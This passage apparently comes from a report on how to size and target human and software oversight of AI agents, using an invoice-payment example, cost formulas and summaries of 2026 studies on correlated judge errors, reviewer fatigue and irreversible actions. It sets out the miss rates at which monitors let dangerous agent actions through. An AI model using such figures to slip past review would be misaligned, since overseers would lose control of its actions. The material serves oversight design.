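Returns diminish quickly in the invoice example. With 10,000 payments a month and a $200 loss per wrong payment, the first approver gains $1,000 a month. A second, independent approver would stop 25 more wrong payments and save $5,000, but its handoff errors would cost about $1,950, and its reviews and false refusals about another $1,950. That leaves about $1,100 to cover another $5,000 of fixed cost. If its misses correlated at 0.5 with the first approver's, the saving would halve, and the second approver would lose money even before the fixed cost.

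Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested Sah and Stiglitz's ideas on 28 language models that accepted or rejected answers, claims and computer programs. Taking a majority of three verdicts from the same model barely helped. Across various kinds of committee, setting the number of required approvals based on the harm from each type of error, and accounting for shared mistakes, cut losses by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. Most of the reduction came from considering the harm from each type of error. The best rule required more approvals when wrong acceptances were more harmful.

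A second check can catch more if it is a different kind from the first. Yang (2026) tested fixed rules and several AI judges on 560 agent actions that should have been blocked, in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. Two judges each missed 10.5% alone and 5.2% together, whereas they would have missed 1.1% together if their errors had been independent. The rules missed 13.4% alone, but the rules and one judge together missed only 1.3%. Per 1,000 dangerous actions, a second judge stopped about 53 that the first had missed, while the rules stopped about 92, despite being less accurate alone. However, the developers had already improved the rules using some of the test cases, and the rules missed 52.9% on an unfamiliar set. A company would therefore need to write rules for its own payments to get a similar benefit.

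### Reviewing only some actions

A company doesn't have to choose between reviewing everything and reviewing nothing. For each action, it can compare the expected saving with the cost of the review, and send the action to the approver only if

(p × d − q) × L > c + f × h

with values that fit that particular action. Xu, Dai and colleagues derive the same kind of rule for deciding when to interrupt an agent. In a test on 1,000 records of real coding work, with estimated losses, selective intervention cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%.

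Suppose 500 of the 10,000 payments could each lose $20,000 and the other 9,500 could each lose $20. The table shows each policy's monthly net gain, with only the loss and the approver's cost changed from the original assumptions.

| Approver | Reviews every payment | Reviews only the 500 large ones |
|---|---|---|
| Software, $0.10 per review | $33,760 | $34,900 |
| Person, $5 per review | −$15,240 | $32,450 |

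Selection makes little difference for the software approver, but it turns the human approver's large loss into a gain nearly as big as the software's. However, the system might mistake a large payment for a small one. If it missed more than about 3% of the large payments, the company would do better to have the software read everything.

Payment size and whether the supplier is new are both useful signals. If 10% of payments to new suppliers are wrong, the minimum loss that justifies a software review falls from $50 to about $4, so even a $20 payment is worth reviewing. If the error rate for established suppliers is 0.2%, a review isn't worthwhile at any amount unless the split's own errors become rarer.

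*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) shows that when an approver can handle only a limited number of cases, the cheapest policy is to review them in order of expected saving, largest first, until capacity runs out or the next case offers no expected saving. Each extra review is therefore expected to save less than the one before. The ranking is only as good as the company's estimates of how likely each action is to be wrong.

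Irreversible actions seem to be rare enough for a person to review each one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool requests from agents and classified 0.8% as irreversible. At that rate, 10,000 actions would include 80 irreversible ones. At $5 per review, checking those 80 would cost $400, compared with $50,000 for checking all 10,000. The 0.8% figure could be wrong, because a language model made the classifications without seeing everything that customers' systems did afterwards. Nearly half of the requests also came from software engineering, so a payments department would have a larger share of irreversible actions.

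Reviewing fewer actions may also improve the reviews. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who is reliable for up to 25 actions and then becomes steadily less attentive. When the system sent all 125 test actions for review, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, 42% of the dangerous ones got through. The result depends partly on the assumed fatigue, but catch rates also fell over Anthropic's test sessions, which suggests that the assumption is reasonable. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each reviewer's load and, when requests exceed the cap, slowing the agents, pausing the less important ones or adding reviewers.

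The company still needs to know whether the actions it doesn't review remain safe. A person could check a random 95 of the 9,500 small payments for $475 a month. At an error rate of 1%, that sample would contain about one wrong payment. If later samples contained five or six, the error rate would have risen enough to make software review of the small payments worthwhile too.
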